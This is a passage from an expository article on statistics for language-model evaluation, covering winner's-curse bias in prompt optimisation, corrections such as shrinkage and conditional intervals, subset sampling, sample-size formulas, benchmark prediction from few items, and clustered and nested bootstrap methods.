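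The formula describes the best-scoring version before the loop applies its adoption threshold. That threshold adds further bias when most changes are harmful. In one of Hu and Tang's examples, a single new version is truly worse than the current one by one standard error. Its measured change is correct on average, but the loop adopts it only when noise makes it look better. This happens about 16% of the time, and the measurement is then too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 4 points, a change that lowers the true score by 4 points would, when adopted, be recorded as an average gain of about 2 points.

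The real loops often faced this situation. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the new versions were improvements, depending on the model and task. The noise was also large. Hu and Tang's per-item variance figures imply that a change measured on 16 items has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points.

To check the formula, they split the 600 items into a mock selection set and a set for estimating true effects. With 16 items in the mock set, the share of the winner's lead that was real ranged from 1% to 51% across nine settings. Over all set sizes, the formula's estimate differed from the observed share by about 6 percentage points on average, or about 3 points when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because they took the formula's inputs from the same data.

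A harder test of the formula used inputs from a separate pilot to predict the overstatement of 72 first-round adoptions in loops with small selection sets. The average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items (predicted 9.0), 3.2 with 64 items (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 items (predicted 1.3). Errors were larger in some individual settings. On the banking task with 16 items, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the overstatement was 12.9.

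The formula assumes fresh items, so it does not cover later rounds, where the loop reuses the same ones. The current instruction was probably selected partly through luck on those items, which makes it harder to beat on them. With 16 items, the measured gain from replacing such an instruction was 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 under the formula. But these errors accumulated from round to round.

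Hu and Tang measured the total overstatement in a pre-registered study with four combinations of model and task and eight random seeds for each. With 16 selection items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the excess was only 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and just missed significance in the fourth.

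They found similar gaps with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already good instruction, and with two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Each row of the table is an average of only four or five runs.

| System and task | Selection items | Gain by the selection score | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
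| Qwen3.5-4B, banking messages | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, banking messages | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, banking messages | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| MIPROv2, banking messages | 16 | about 5 | −1.6 |

An inflated gain can still be large, as the first GEPA row shows. GEPA's held-out gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256, partly because a small set leaves more of the budget for trying new instructions. In the pre-registered loops, a larger set led to better instructions for sorting questions but not for mathematics. A set of 16 items can therefore be large enough for choosing an instruction but far too small for measuring how good it is.

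### Correcting the estimate

If researchers keep the results for all candidates, they can correct the winner's estimate by shrinkage. They first estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured effects, which gives 20 − 16 = 4 in the noisy example. They then multiply the winner's measured lead by the real share and add the result to the group average. In the same example, this reduces the lead from 8.4 points to 1.7.

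With 20 candidates, that variance is uncertain. In roughly three out of ten such experiments it would fall below 16, so the estimate of τ² would be zero and the method would treat every difference as noise. Shrinkage also works poorly when one candidate is truly exceptional, as Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) warn in *Valuing Winners*. If 19 categories had no effect and one had an effect of 15 points, the shrunken estimate of that effect would typically be about 7 points.

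Shrinkage removes the bias only if the true effects follow the distribution the method assumes. In simulations based on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, Andrews and colleagues found that shrinkage reduced the bias for the selected neighbourhoods but did not eliminate it. Shrinkage also does not correct any error that all candidates share. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, it removed most of the overstatement on average, but the remaining error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

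Andrews and colleagues propose a correction that requires no assumptions about how the true effects vary. Because the winner's measured effect must exceed the runner-up's, it follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's value, given that value. For any supposed true effect, researchers can then calculate the chance of a measurement at least as high as the one they observed. The corrected estimate is the true effect that makes this chance 50%. The 95% interval runs from the effect that makes it 2.5% to the effect that makes it 97.5%.

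This table applies the method to independent measurements with a standard error of 4 points. It gives the correction and the interval limits relative to the winner's measured effect.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.0 | −8 to +8 |
| 4 points | −1.3 | −16 to +8 |
| 2 points | −4.3 | −30 to +7 |

The conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one when the winner is clear, but it can become too wide to be useful when the winner leads narrowly. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which limits the width using a band wide enough to cover all candidates at once. For 20 candidates, that band extends about 12 points either way. The hybrid guarantees coverage only on average over the possible winners, whereas the conditional interval guarantees it for each one. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the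 hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

Candidates tested on the same prompts usually have correlated errors, so the simple calculation in the table does not apply to them directly. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers an interval that allows for any dependence between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds randomisation to the conditional approach and names top-ranked models on leaderboards as one application.

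Researchers can avoid these calculations by estimating the winner's effect on prompts they did not use to choose it, where the ordinary interval is valid. If they get those prompts by splitting the 100 per category in half, the estimates are less precise, with a standard error of 5.7 points in each half. The true effect in the category they choose is then only 1.2 points above the average instead of 1.7, and the interval for it is 1.4 times as wide as with all 100 prompts.

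Using new prompts is more efficient because researchers need them only for the winning category. In the example, 100 new prompts for that category add 5% to the original 2,000, and researchers can still use all of the original prompts to choose the winner.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this in their loops by scoring the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 unused items. This used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias. The reported gain was then typically off by 5.7 points instead of 15.5. A typical gain is no bigger than that, so researchers would need a few hundred items to measure a gain of a few points. They also split the selection set, using one half to choose a new instruction and the other to confirm it before adoption. With 16 items, these loops ended 1.6 points below the ordinary ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

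No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the two halves of the data and averages the two estimates, was best at reducing bias. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate was best. Methods that resample the data, including some that rerun the selection inside a bootstrap, often had small errors when the differences were moderate, but they were sensitive to their settings.

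Comparing uncorrected averages over all the data was also the best way to pick the better treatment. Researchers can therefore use all their data to choose a treatment and correct only the estimate they report. But the correction makes that estimate noisier, so they may no longer be able to tell whether the chosen treatment beats the existing default.

### When separate data leave the bias in place

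Separate data remove the bias only if analysts measure the winner's outcomes on them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the case where analysts instead predict those outcomes with a statistical model.

In one of their examples, analysts choose a treatment level between 0 and 1. The outcome rises steadily up to a level of 0.9 and then drops to zero at 1. The analysts fit a straight line through the origin, whose typical error is only about 18% of the maximum outcome. The line is highest at level 1, where it predicts 95% of the maximum, but the true outcome is zero. With plenty of data, a line fitted to a second sample would be almost the same, so splitting the data would confirm the false prediction. Picking the highest prediction favours levels where the model overestimates the outcome, and new data don't correct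 an error caused by the model's form.

More flexible models can have the same problem, because the methods that prevent overfitting also introduce systematic errors. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States and set the employment rates so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Evaluations with predictive models still reported employment gains of around 60%.

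They also explain that the problem does not arise when there are a limited number of options, each applied to everyone and scored by a plain average. Most prompt evaluations are of this kind. If researchers choose one of 20 instructions and then run it on new prompts with known correct answers, its average score on those prompts is an unbiased estimate.

The problem can return when the score is a prediction. For instance, a statistical model might estimate performance on a full benchmark from a few items. Or a system might send each prompt to the model it predicts will do best, and its developers might estimate the benefit from similar predictions.

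The bias can also persist when an automated judge overrates certain styles of answer. Suppose the judge's systematic errors and the instructions' true quality each have a standard deviation of 2 points across the 20 instructions. Even with unlimited prompts, the judge would score the winner 5.3 points above the average, though the winner's true lead would be 2.6 points. Scoring new prompts with the same judge would give 5.3 again. To detect the error, researchers would need human labels or another measure whose errors are unrelated to the judge's.

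## Experiments that draw small subsets from a completed evaluation

Once researchers have scored every prompt in an evaluation, they can measure directly how much chance affects an estimate from a small subset. They draw a small random subset of the recorded scores, calculate the effect in that subset, compare it with the effect in the full set, and repeat this many times. Because they reuse the recorded scores, only the choice of prompts varies between draws, while the model's answers, the wording of the prompts and the judge's decisions stay the same.

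The design leaves out selection, so the spread of the random estimates usually understates how wrong an exploratory estimate can be.

### The error of a random subset

Researchers don't need to draw the subsets to know how much the estimates will vary. For a random subset of n prompts from a full set of N,

variance of the subset's estimate = (1 − n/N) × S² / n,

where S² is the variance of the paired differences across all N prompts. The factor 1 − n/N reflects the fact that the subset is already part of the full set. It is close to 1 for a small subset and reaches zero when the subset includes everything. For a random three of the eight questions about emergent misalignment, the formula gives the typical error of 5.4 points.

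Suppose an evaluation scores answers to 1,000 prompts as right or wrong, and after a change the model gains 120 correct answers and loses 80. The outcome changes on 20% of prompts, and the true gain on the full set is 4 percentage points. The paired difference is 1 on 120 prompts, −1 on 80 and 0 on the rest, so its variance, S², is about 0.20 − 0.04², or 0.198.

| Prompts in the subset | Standard error for the full set's result, in points | Standard error for a wider population of prompts, in points |
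|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.4 |

With 50 prompts, the standard error is larger than the gain. About one subset in five would show a loss, and another one in ten would show no change. With 400 prompts, only about one in a hundred would show a loss.

The last column uses the ordinary formula, s/√n, because the 1,000 prompts are themselves a sample. Estimates from larger and larger subsets always converge to the full set's result, so a graph of that convergence doesn't show that the full set is large enough. The subset's overlap with the full set also makes its estimate look more accurate than it is. An estimate from 400 prompts typically differs from the result on all 1,000 by 1.7 points, but from the result on the 600 unused prompts by 2.9 points.

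### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference of a given size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / δ².

Here δ is the true difference, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, at 80%. An estimate is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Substituting s/√n for the standard error gives the formula.

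Detecting the 4-point gain requires n = 7.85 × 0.198 / 0.04², or roughly 970 paired prompts, so the full set of 1,000 is barely large enough. A 2-point gain would need about 3,900 prompts if the same share of outcomes changed. If only 10% of outcomes changed, about 480 prompts would be enough for a 4-point gain. With 50 prompts and 20% of outcomes changing, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power is about 16 points, which would require nine in ten of the changes to be improvements.

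These figures apply to the wider population of prompts. If researchers only want to know whether the result on these 1,000 prompts is above zero, the factor 1 − n/N reduces the required subset size to about 490.

Miller's example gives a similar number, 969 questions, for a 3-point difference and a variance of 1/9. That variance seems to be a slip. In the example, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so the variance of the differences is 1/12 and about 730 questions are needed. Another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, has the same slip. With the variance corrected there, collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

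### A benchmark with a quarter of its cases held out

*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the decision-making part of a ticket machine, which has to plan routes, calculate fares and respond to disruptions. The benchmark has 955 cases from six metro systems. Hendriks used 717 of them to generate training examples for small versions of Qwen 3.5 and held out the other 238 for testing. The paper compares models on the held-out cases and on all 955. The table shows differences on a 100-point score, with 95% intervals. Labels such as 4B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

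| Comparison | 238 held-out cases | All 955 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B minus untrained 4B | +1.97 (−0.17 to +4.16) | +1.72 (+0.72 to +2.74) |
| Trained 27B minus untrained 27B | −0.94 (−2.26 to +0.39) | −1.09 (−1.82 to −0.38) |
| Trained 4B minus GPT-5.4 | −0.05 (−1.80 to +1.70) | +0.01 (−0.93 to +0.94) |
| Trained 9B minus untrained 35B | −1.10 (−3.34 to +1.07) | −0.95 (−1.91 to +0.01) |

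The held-out intervals are about twice as wide as the full-set intervals, as expected with a quarter of the cases, and all four include zero. On the full set, the gain at 4B and the loss at 27B are significant. If the true gain at 4B is about 1.7 points, the sample-size formula gives a minimum of roughly 670 cases, so a test on 238 cases would probably not have detected it.

The estimates from the 238-case subset differed from the full results by no more than 0.25 points. This close agreement was partly luck, because the published intervals imply that a random 238 of the 955 cases would typically miss the full result by 0.6 to 0.9 points in these comparisons. The agreement therefore doesn't show that 238 cases can reliably measure such differences to within a quarter of a point.

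The two columns also differ in more than size. Hendriks added 15 of the held-out cases deliberately and drew the other 223 at random within each metro system. More importantly, the full set includes the 717 cases behind the training examples, which could favour the trained models, though there is little sign that it did. Subtracting the held-out results from the full set's shows a gain of about 1.6 points for the trained 4B model on those 717 cases, slightly less than on the held-out ones. The trained 27B model did worse than the untrained one even on cases it might have learned from. Still, the narrow interval for the 4B gain on the full set is weaker evidence about new cases than it appears, because three quarters of the data are not independent of the training.

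### Drawing whole datasets

When an evaluation combines many datasets, the result also depends on which datasets it includes. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) examined this in *From tests to effect sizes*, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. The task was to find names in text, such as those of people and places. They compared three older language models, each trained in two ways, which gives six systems and 15 pairs. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of names it found with the share of its answers that were right.

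The study first estimated the uncertainty of each average difference from repeated training runs and resampled test sentences, then repeated the calculation with random subsets of 10 datasets. In the first analysis, 13 of the 15 effect sizes were above 2 in absolute value, the study's rough threshold for significance, compared with only eight in the analysis with 10 datasets.

Sälevä and colleagues define effect size as the average difference divided by its standard error, so it can fall even when the difference between the models stays the same. For the pair with the largest gap, the average difference was 12.24 points and the effect size fell from 41.7 to 3.6. The implied standard error rose from about 0.3 points to 3.4, while random subsets still give a difference of 12.24 points on average. The standardised effect for emergent misalignment was instead divided by the spread of individual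 scores, which does not shrink as the number of prompts grows.

Most of the drop from 41.7 to 3.6 comes from counting the variation between datasets, and the rest comes from using only 10 of them. The small standard error in the first analysis implies that it held the 61 datasets fixed, so it ignored how much the gap varies between datasets. If we work backwards from the subsets with the formula above, an analysis that treated the 61 datasets as a sample from a wider population would give an effect size of about 8.

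For some pairs, this variation makes even the direction of the difference uncertain. Training mBERT on all the datasets together lowered its average score by 3.6 points compared with training it on each dataset separately. The effect size was −10 with the datasets fixed and −0.7 with subsets of 10. If the subset estimates are roughly normal, nearly a quarter of the subsets would show an improvement.

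More test questions within each dataset would not make the results much more reliable. In a separate test of question answering in 12 languages, the standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, the average standard deviation from new answers and resampled questions was only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

### Subsets chosen to represent the whole

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so some researchers try to choose a few items that predict the full score better than random ones would. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 curated questions to estimate scores on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU. Its estimates were off by under 2% on average, whereas the plain average of 100 random questions would typically be off by almost 4 points.

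Their method uses the records of models that have already answered every question. It fits a model from educational testing, item response theory, in which

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β)).

Here θ describes a language model's abilities, α describes which abilities a question draws on, and β describes how hard it is. The new model's answers to the chosen questions give an estimate of θ, which is used to predict the model's answers to the rest. The most accurate version combines this prediction with a weighted average of the new model's scores on the chosen questions.

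Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method received full results for some models and results on only 50 items for each new model. In one test, they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the others. In the other, they provided full results for the weakest half of the models and used the top 30% as the new ones. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average error in points for six of the methods.

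| Method with 50 items | New models similar to known ones | New models stronger than known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Weighted average of representative items | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random items with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

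Choosing the items carefully made little difference. The method in the second row groups items that the known models tend to get right or wrong together, takes one from each group and weights it by the group's size. It did no better than choosing items at random. Searching through 10,000 subsets lowered the regression's error by only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from learning how scores on the subset relate to the full score.

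That relationship did not hold for stronger models. The regression was fitted to models that mostly failed the harder items, so it had little information about what success on them implies. This type of regression also pulls predictions towards the average of the known models, so it probably underestimated the new ones. Using 200 items instead of 50 reduced the regression's error on random items only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0. As in the straight-line example of Bastani and colleagues, the error is mostly in the prediction and not in the sample.

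The test was severe, since a developer would normally have results from more recent models than the weakest half. But the problem extends beyond that split. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the methods that rely on known models had larger errors for new models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of the known models.

The method in the last row, augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses predictions more cautiously. It fits a regression that predicts the new model's score on each item from the known models' scores, and then calculates

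estimate = average score on the subset + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the subset).

Suppose a model gets 70% right on 50 items drawn at random from 1,000, and the predictions average 68% for those items and 62% for the rest. The subset was probably easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to 70 − 0.95 × 6, or 64.3%. Any prediction error that is the same for every item cancels, and if the predictions are uninformative, the result is close to the subset's plain average.

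This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but it lowered the error by only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers could test more random items instead, and they claim that the plain average with twice as many items beats every method. Their averages for similar models don't support this, since the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items and the best regression had 2.7 with 50. For stronger models, the plain average with 100 items did beat every method with 50.

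*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found more benefit in choosing items rather than sampling them at random. Its procedure adds one item at a time, favouring items that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate those already in the subset. It then predicts the full score with a regression that includes pairs of items as well as single ones. With full results from 30 or more models, this gave smaller errors than earlier methods and than regression on random items, but it performed poorly with results from only a few models. The prediction still relies on a regression fitted to earlier models, so the warning about stronger models applies here too.

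### Total scores and differences between models

A subset large enough to estimate a model's score may be too small to measure a change in that score. In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose the score rises from 70% to 74%. With 50 random prompts, the standard error is about 6 points for each score and also for the paired difference. That may be acceptable for placing a model at around 70%, but it is too large for measuring a gain of 4 points. Pairing helps more when the two versions are nearly identical. If only 5% of outcomes changed, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3 points.

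Zhang and colleagues measured only errors in total scores. Bowyer and colleagues also checked how well their predictions preserved the ranking of models, and they report better rankings than earlier methods. One of their measures is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It can be high even when the predictions fail to separate models with similar scores, because a wide range of models includes many pairs that are easy to order.

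Hendriks ranks 25 entries on the ticket-machine benchmark, with overall scores from 57 to 92, but the top 11 are within 3.2 points of one another. Only 55 of the 300 pairs are between two of those 11. A subset that ordered those 11 at random and got every other pair right would still have an average τ of about 0.82.

Prediction errors can cancel out when two models are compared, or they can bias the difference. If a method underestimates both models by the same 13 points, the difference between them is still correct. But a regression that pulls scores towards an average also pulls them towards each other. If predictions differed by only half a point for each point of true difference, a 4-point gain would appear as 2 points on average, however many items were used. The observed difference on a random subset doesn't have this bias, and its paired standard error measures the remaining uncertainty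 without assuming anything about how the new model resembles earlier ones.

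## How the bootstrap works when prompts come in groups

Drawing many small subsets from a completed evaluation shows how much an estimate varies, but it requires scores for the full set. Researchers who have only one sample of prompts can use the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. They treat the sample as a stand-in for the population and draw new samples from it. For the average difference between two conditions on n prompts, the procedure is:

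1. Draw n prompts at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the average difference on the drawn prompts.
3. Repeat these two steps thousands of times and keep every result.
4. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the range between their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

The range in the last step is called the percentile interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) considers 1,000 redraws adequate for rough work and recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy matters. Extra redraws only reduce the randomness that comes from redrawing. The results stay centred on the original estimate regardless of the number of redraws, so the bootstrap can measure an estimate's precision but can't improve the estimate.

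For a plain average, the formula s/√n gives almost the same standard error as the bootstrap, so Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the estimate or the sampling scheme is complicated. The bootstrap is useful because the same steps also work for statistics without a simple standard-error formula, such as a rank correlation or a score from a fitted model.

### Why related prompts make the interval too narrow

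Redrawing single prompts is only valid if the prompts are independent draws from the population, and in many evaluations they are not. A reading test may have several questions about the same passage, and a safety test may consist of a few templates filled in with different names or topics. If one template is easy, all of its prompts are easy. The same problem arises when researchers collect many answers to each prompt and redraw single answers.

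For groups of m prompts each, with n prompts in total,

variance of the mean = (S²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here S² is the variance across prompts and ρ is the correlation between two prompts in the same group. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It is 1 if prompts in the same group are no more alike than prompts from different groups, and m if prompts in the same group always give the same result. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

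In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts showed a gain of 4 percentage points with an ordinary standard error of 1.4 points. Suppose the prompts come from 50 templates with 20 prompts each, and the paired differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The correct standard error is 3.6 points, and the gain is no longer close to significant.

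Writing 20 more prompts for each template would lower the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.5. Writing 50 more templates with 20 prompts each would take the same number of new prompts but lower it to 2.6.

The same formula applies to repeated answers, with the prompt as the group. In Miller's example of questions with evenly spread difficulty, two answers to the same question have a correlation of one third. With ten answers per question, the design effect is 4, so treating all the answers as independent would give a standard error half as large as it should be.

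Miller gives a formula that works without estimating ρ and allows groups of different sizes:

clustered variance of the mean = (1/n²) × the sum over groups of (the group's total deviation)².

To calculate a clustered standard error, researchers subtract the overall average from each prompt's score, add up these deviations within each group, and square each group's total. They calculate the variance from these squares and take its square root. If the prompts in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations accumulate and the variance rises. If the prompts are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the variance is close to the ordinary variance. To compare two conditions, researchers apply the same formula to the paired differences.

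Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last two columns of the table follow from the ratios he reports.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |
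| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but for estimating an average score, its effective number of independent questions is only about a third of RACE-H's.

### Redrawing whole groups

The block bootstrap applies the same principle by redrawing groups instead of single prompts:

1. Define groups so that prompts in different groups are independent, for example by template, passage or source document.
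2. Draw as many groups as the data contain, with replacement. Each drawn group brings all of its prompts and answers, under both conditions.
3. If a group comes up more than once, treat each copy as a separate group.
4. Recompute the whole statistic on the drawn data.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the standard deviation and percentiles as before.

Keeping both conditions together when resampling preserves the pairing. If researchers redrew the prompts separately for each condition, differences in prompt difficulty would no longer cancel out, and the interval would usually be too wide.

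Burnat and Davidson used this method in their pilot on evaluation framings. They resampled the 20 requests with replacement, keeping all 84 responses to each drawn request across wordings, framings and models. They also gave each drawn copy a new label. Without new labels, two copies of a request would merge into one large group. This would not change a plain average, but it would matter when the recomputed analysis uses the groups, for instance to calculate clustered standard errors.

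Which groups to resample depends on how the prompts were created. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage of text. If each template contains several prompts and each prompt has several answers, resampling whole templates covers all three levels, because each template is drawn together with its prompts and their answers.

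Grouping sometimes widens the intervals only modestly. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, four language models each wrote one proposal per set for 200 sets of scientific literature. Comparing the four proposals in pairs gives six comparisons per set, or 1,200 in total. Redrawing the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals for the models' ability scores by 11 to 27%. By the design-effect formula, this corresponds to a within-group correlation of only about 0.05 to 0.12. The ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 redraws.

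When the right grouping is unclear, researchers can try more than one. *SameFact* (2026) tests whether models respond differently when the same safety facts reach them through different interfaces. Its main intervals come from redrawing matched pairs of safe and unsafe cases. As a check, it also redraws 43 template families, and then 51 groups defined by template family and context. With both groupings, models still differed in how they reacted to framing, and the differences were highly significant. The reported p-values, all below 10⁻²⁰, are far smaller than about 50 groups can support, but the conclusion does not depend on which grouping is right.

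### Block, cluster, nested and stratified versions

The name "block bootstrap" comes from the study of time series. Hans Künsch described a version in 1989 for measurements taken in sequence, where neighbouring values tend to be similar. His method redraws runs of consecutive observations and joins them, so that most neighbours stay together. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, used three-month blocks for a model that forecasts patent publications and public interest in AI. Their test period was one year, so each redraw has only four blocks.

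*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested whether ways of routing text through a language model's sub-networks differ by less than 0.03 in prediction error. It used blocks of 5 and 10 consecutive batches of text, and reports that the blocks widened the intervals by at most 9% and changed no conclusion. For the most different pair, however, the printed interval with blocks of 5 runs from −0.031 to −0.019, slightly beyond the 0.03 limit. Whether that pair counts as equivalent therefore depends on rounding or on block length.

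Prompts in language model evaluations usually have no natural order, so a block is a group of prompts. Many researchers call this version a cluster bootstrap.

| Version | What each redraw contains |
|---|---|
| Block, in a time series | Runs of consecutive observations |
| Cluster | Whole groups, with everything in them |
| Nested, or hierarchical | Redrawn groups, and redrawn observations within each of them |
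| Stratified | Separate redraws within each category, so every category keeps its place |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the nested version as more conservative than the cluster version. The observed group averages already differ partly because each group contains a limited number of observations, so also redrawing the observations within each group counts this variation twice. The excess is small when most of the variation is between groups.

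A stratified bootstrap is appropriate when the categories are fixed by design. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes combining the stratified and nested versions for AI agents that operate computer applications. This method never redraws the applications, because test developers choose them deliberately. Within each application, it redraws the scenarios, then the environment settings, then the repeated attempts. According to the paper, redrawing only the attempts would dramatically understate the uncertainty. The resulting interval covers new scenarios in the same applications but not new applications.

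Stratifying can also make intervals too narrow. The bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((k − 1)/k), where k is the number of independent units drawn. In a stratified bootstrap, k is the number in each category, not the total. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives the example of a British survey on welfare fraud with two people in each category, where the standard error would be too small by a factor of √(1/2), making it about 29% too low. An evaluation with many categories and two templates in each would have the same problem.

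### An interval for the eight questions

For the eight questions on emergent misalignment, which have a mean gap of 12.9 points, the bootstrap result depends heavily on what researchers redraw. Each question is a group, so researchers draw eight questions with replacement each time, along with the gap measured on each one.

The standard error is 3.9 points, and the 95% percentile interval runs from 5.8 to 21.1. About one redraw in ten contains neither of the two questions on wishes and power, and the mean gap is then typically about 7 points. About one in 40 contains those two questions five or more times in total, and the mean gap is then around 22 points.

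Redrawing only the answers gives a much narrower interval. Schreiber and Goldstein's figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points for scores (the summary gap of 11.7 divided by the standardised effect of 0.78). With 100 answers per question from each model, the mean gap has a standard error of at most about 0.75 points.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | Kind of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
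| Redraw answers, keep the questions | at most 0.75 | about 11.4 to 14.4 | New answers to these eight questions |
| Redraw questions, take percentiles | 3.9 | 5.8 to 21.1 | New questions of the same kind |
| t interval from the eight gaps | 4.2 | 3.0 to 22.8 | New questions of the same kind |

The last two intervals estimate the same quantity, but the percentile interval is about 23% narrower for two reasons. The bootstrap's standard error is smaller by a factor of √(7/8), because the sample is slightly less spread out than the population it represents. The t interval also uses a multiplier of 2.36 instead of roughly 2, because eight gaps give only a rough estimate of the spread.

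The percentile interval reflects the lopsided shape of the data, extending 7.1 points below the mean and 8.2 above it, while the t interval is symmetrical. With only eight questions, the t interval's extra width is probably more important than the percentile interval's shape, so the t interval is the safer choice. However, it assumes that the mean varies roughly normally, which is less plausible when two of the eight gaps are so extreme.

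A nested bootstrap, which redraws the questions and then the answers to each one, would raise the standard error only from 3.9 to about 4.0, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also redraws groups instead of single answers. One model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 5.25% of the time, with an interval from 0 to 15.25%. The rates in the paper are consistent with 400 answers per model. If those answers were independent, the interval would be about 3 to 7%.

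The untrained model in the same study gave no misaligned answers, so its bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. Its true rate could still be above zero. A redraw can only contain outcomes already in the data, so the interval has no width when all the outcomes are the same. Even 400 independent answers with no misaligned ones would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%.

### Three templates and 192 items

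In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) directly compare two groupings of the same data. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models (a family of small open models) prefer the repeated name, "John". They identified attention heads (components that move information between words) that seemed to cause the error, then replaced the output of those heads with an average taken from other prompts.

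The effect is the change in the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. This preference is measured as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores behind the model's word probabilities. Each of the 192 test items is a pair of names, tested in both orders. An item-clustered bootstrap resamples items and keeps both orders together. A nested bootstrap resamples the sentence templates first, then the items within each drawn template. Both methods repeat this 10,000 times.

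| Model | Effect | Interval, redrawing items | Interval, redrawing templates and then items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, separately trained | +0.180 | 0.110 to 0.248 | 0.004 to 0.362 |
| Pythia 160M | +0.804 | 0.657 to 0.958 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.285 | 0.210 to 0.362 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
| Pythia 1B | +0.381 | 0.315 to 0.450 | 0.165 to 0.640 |

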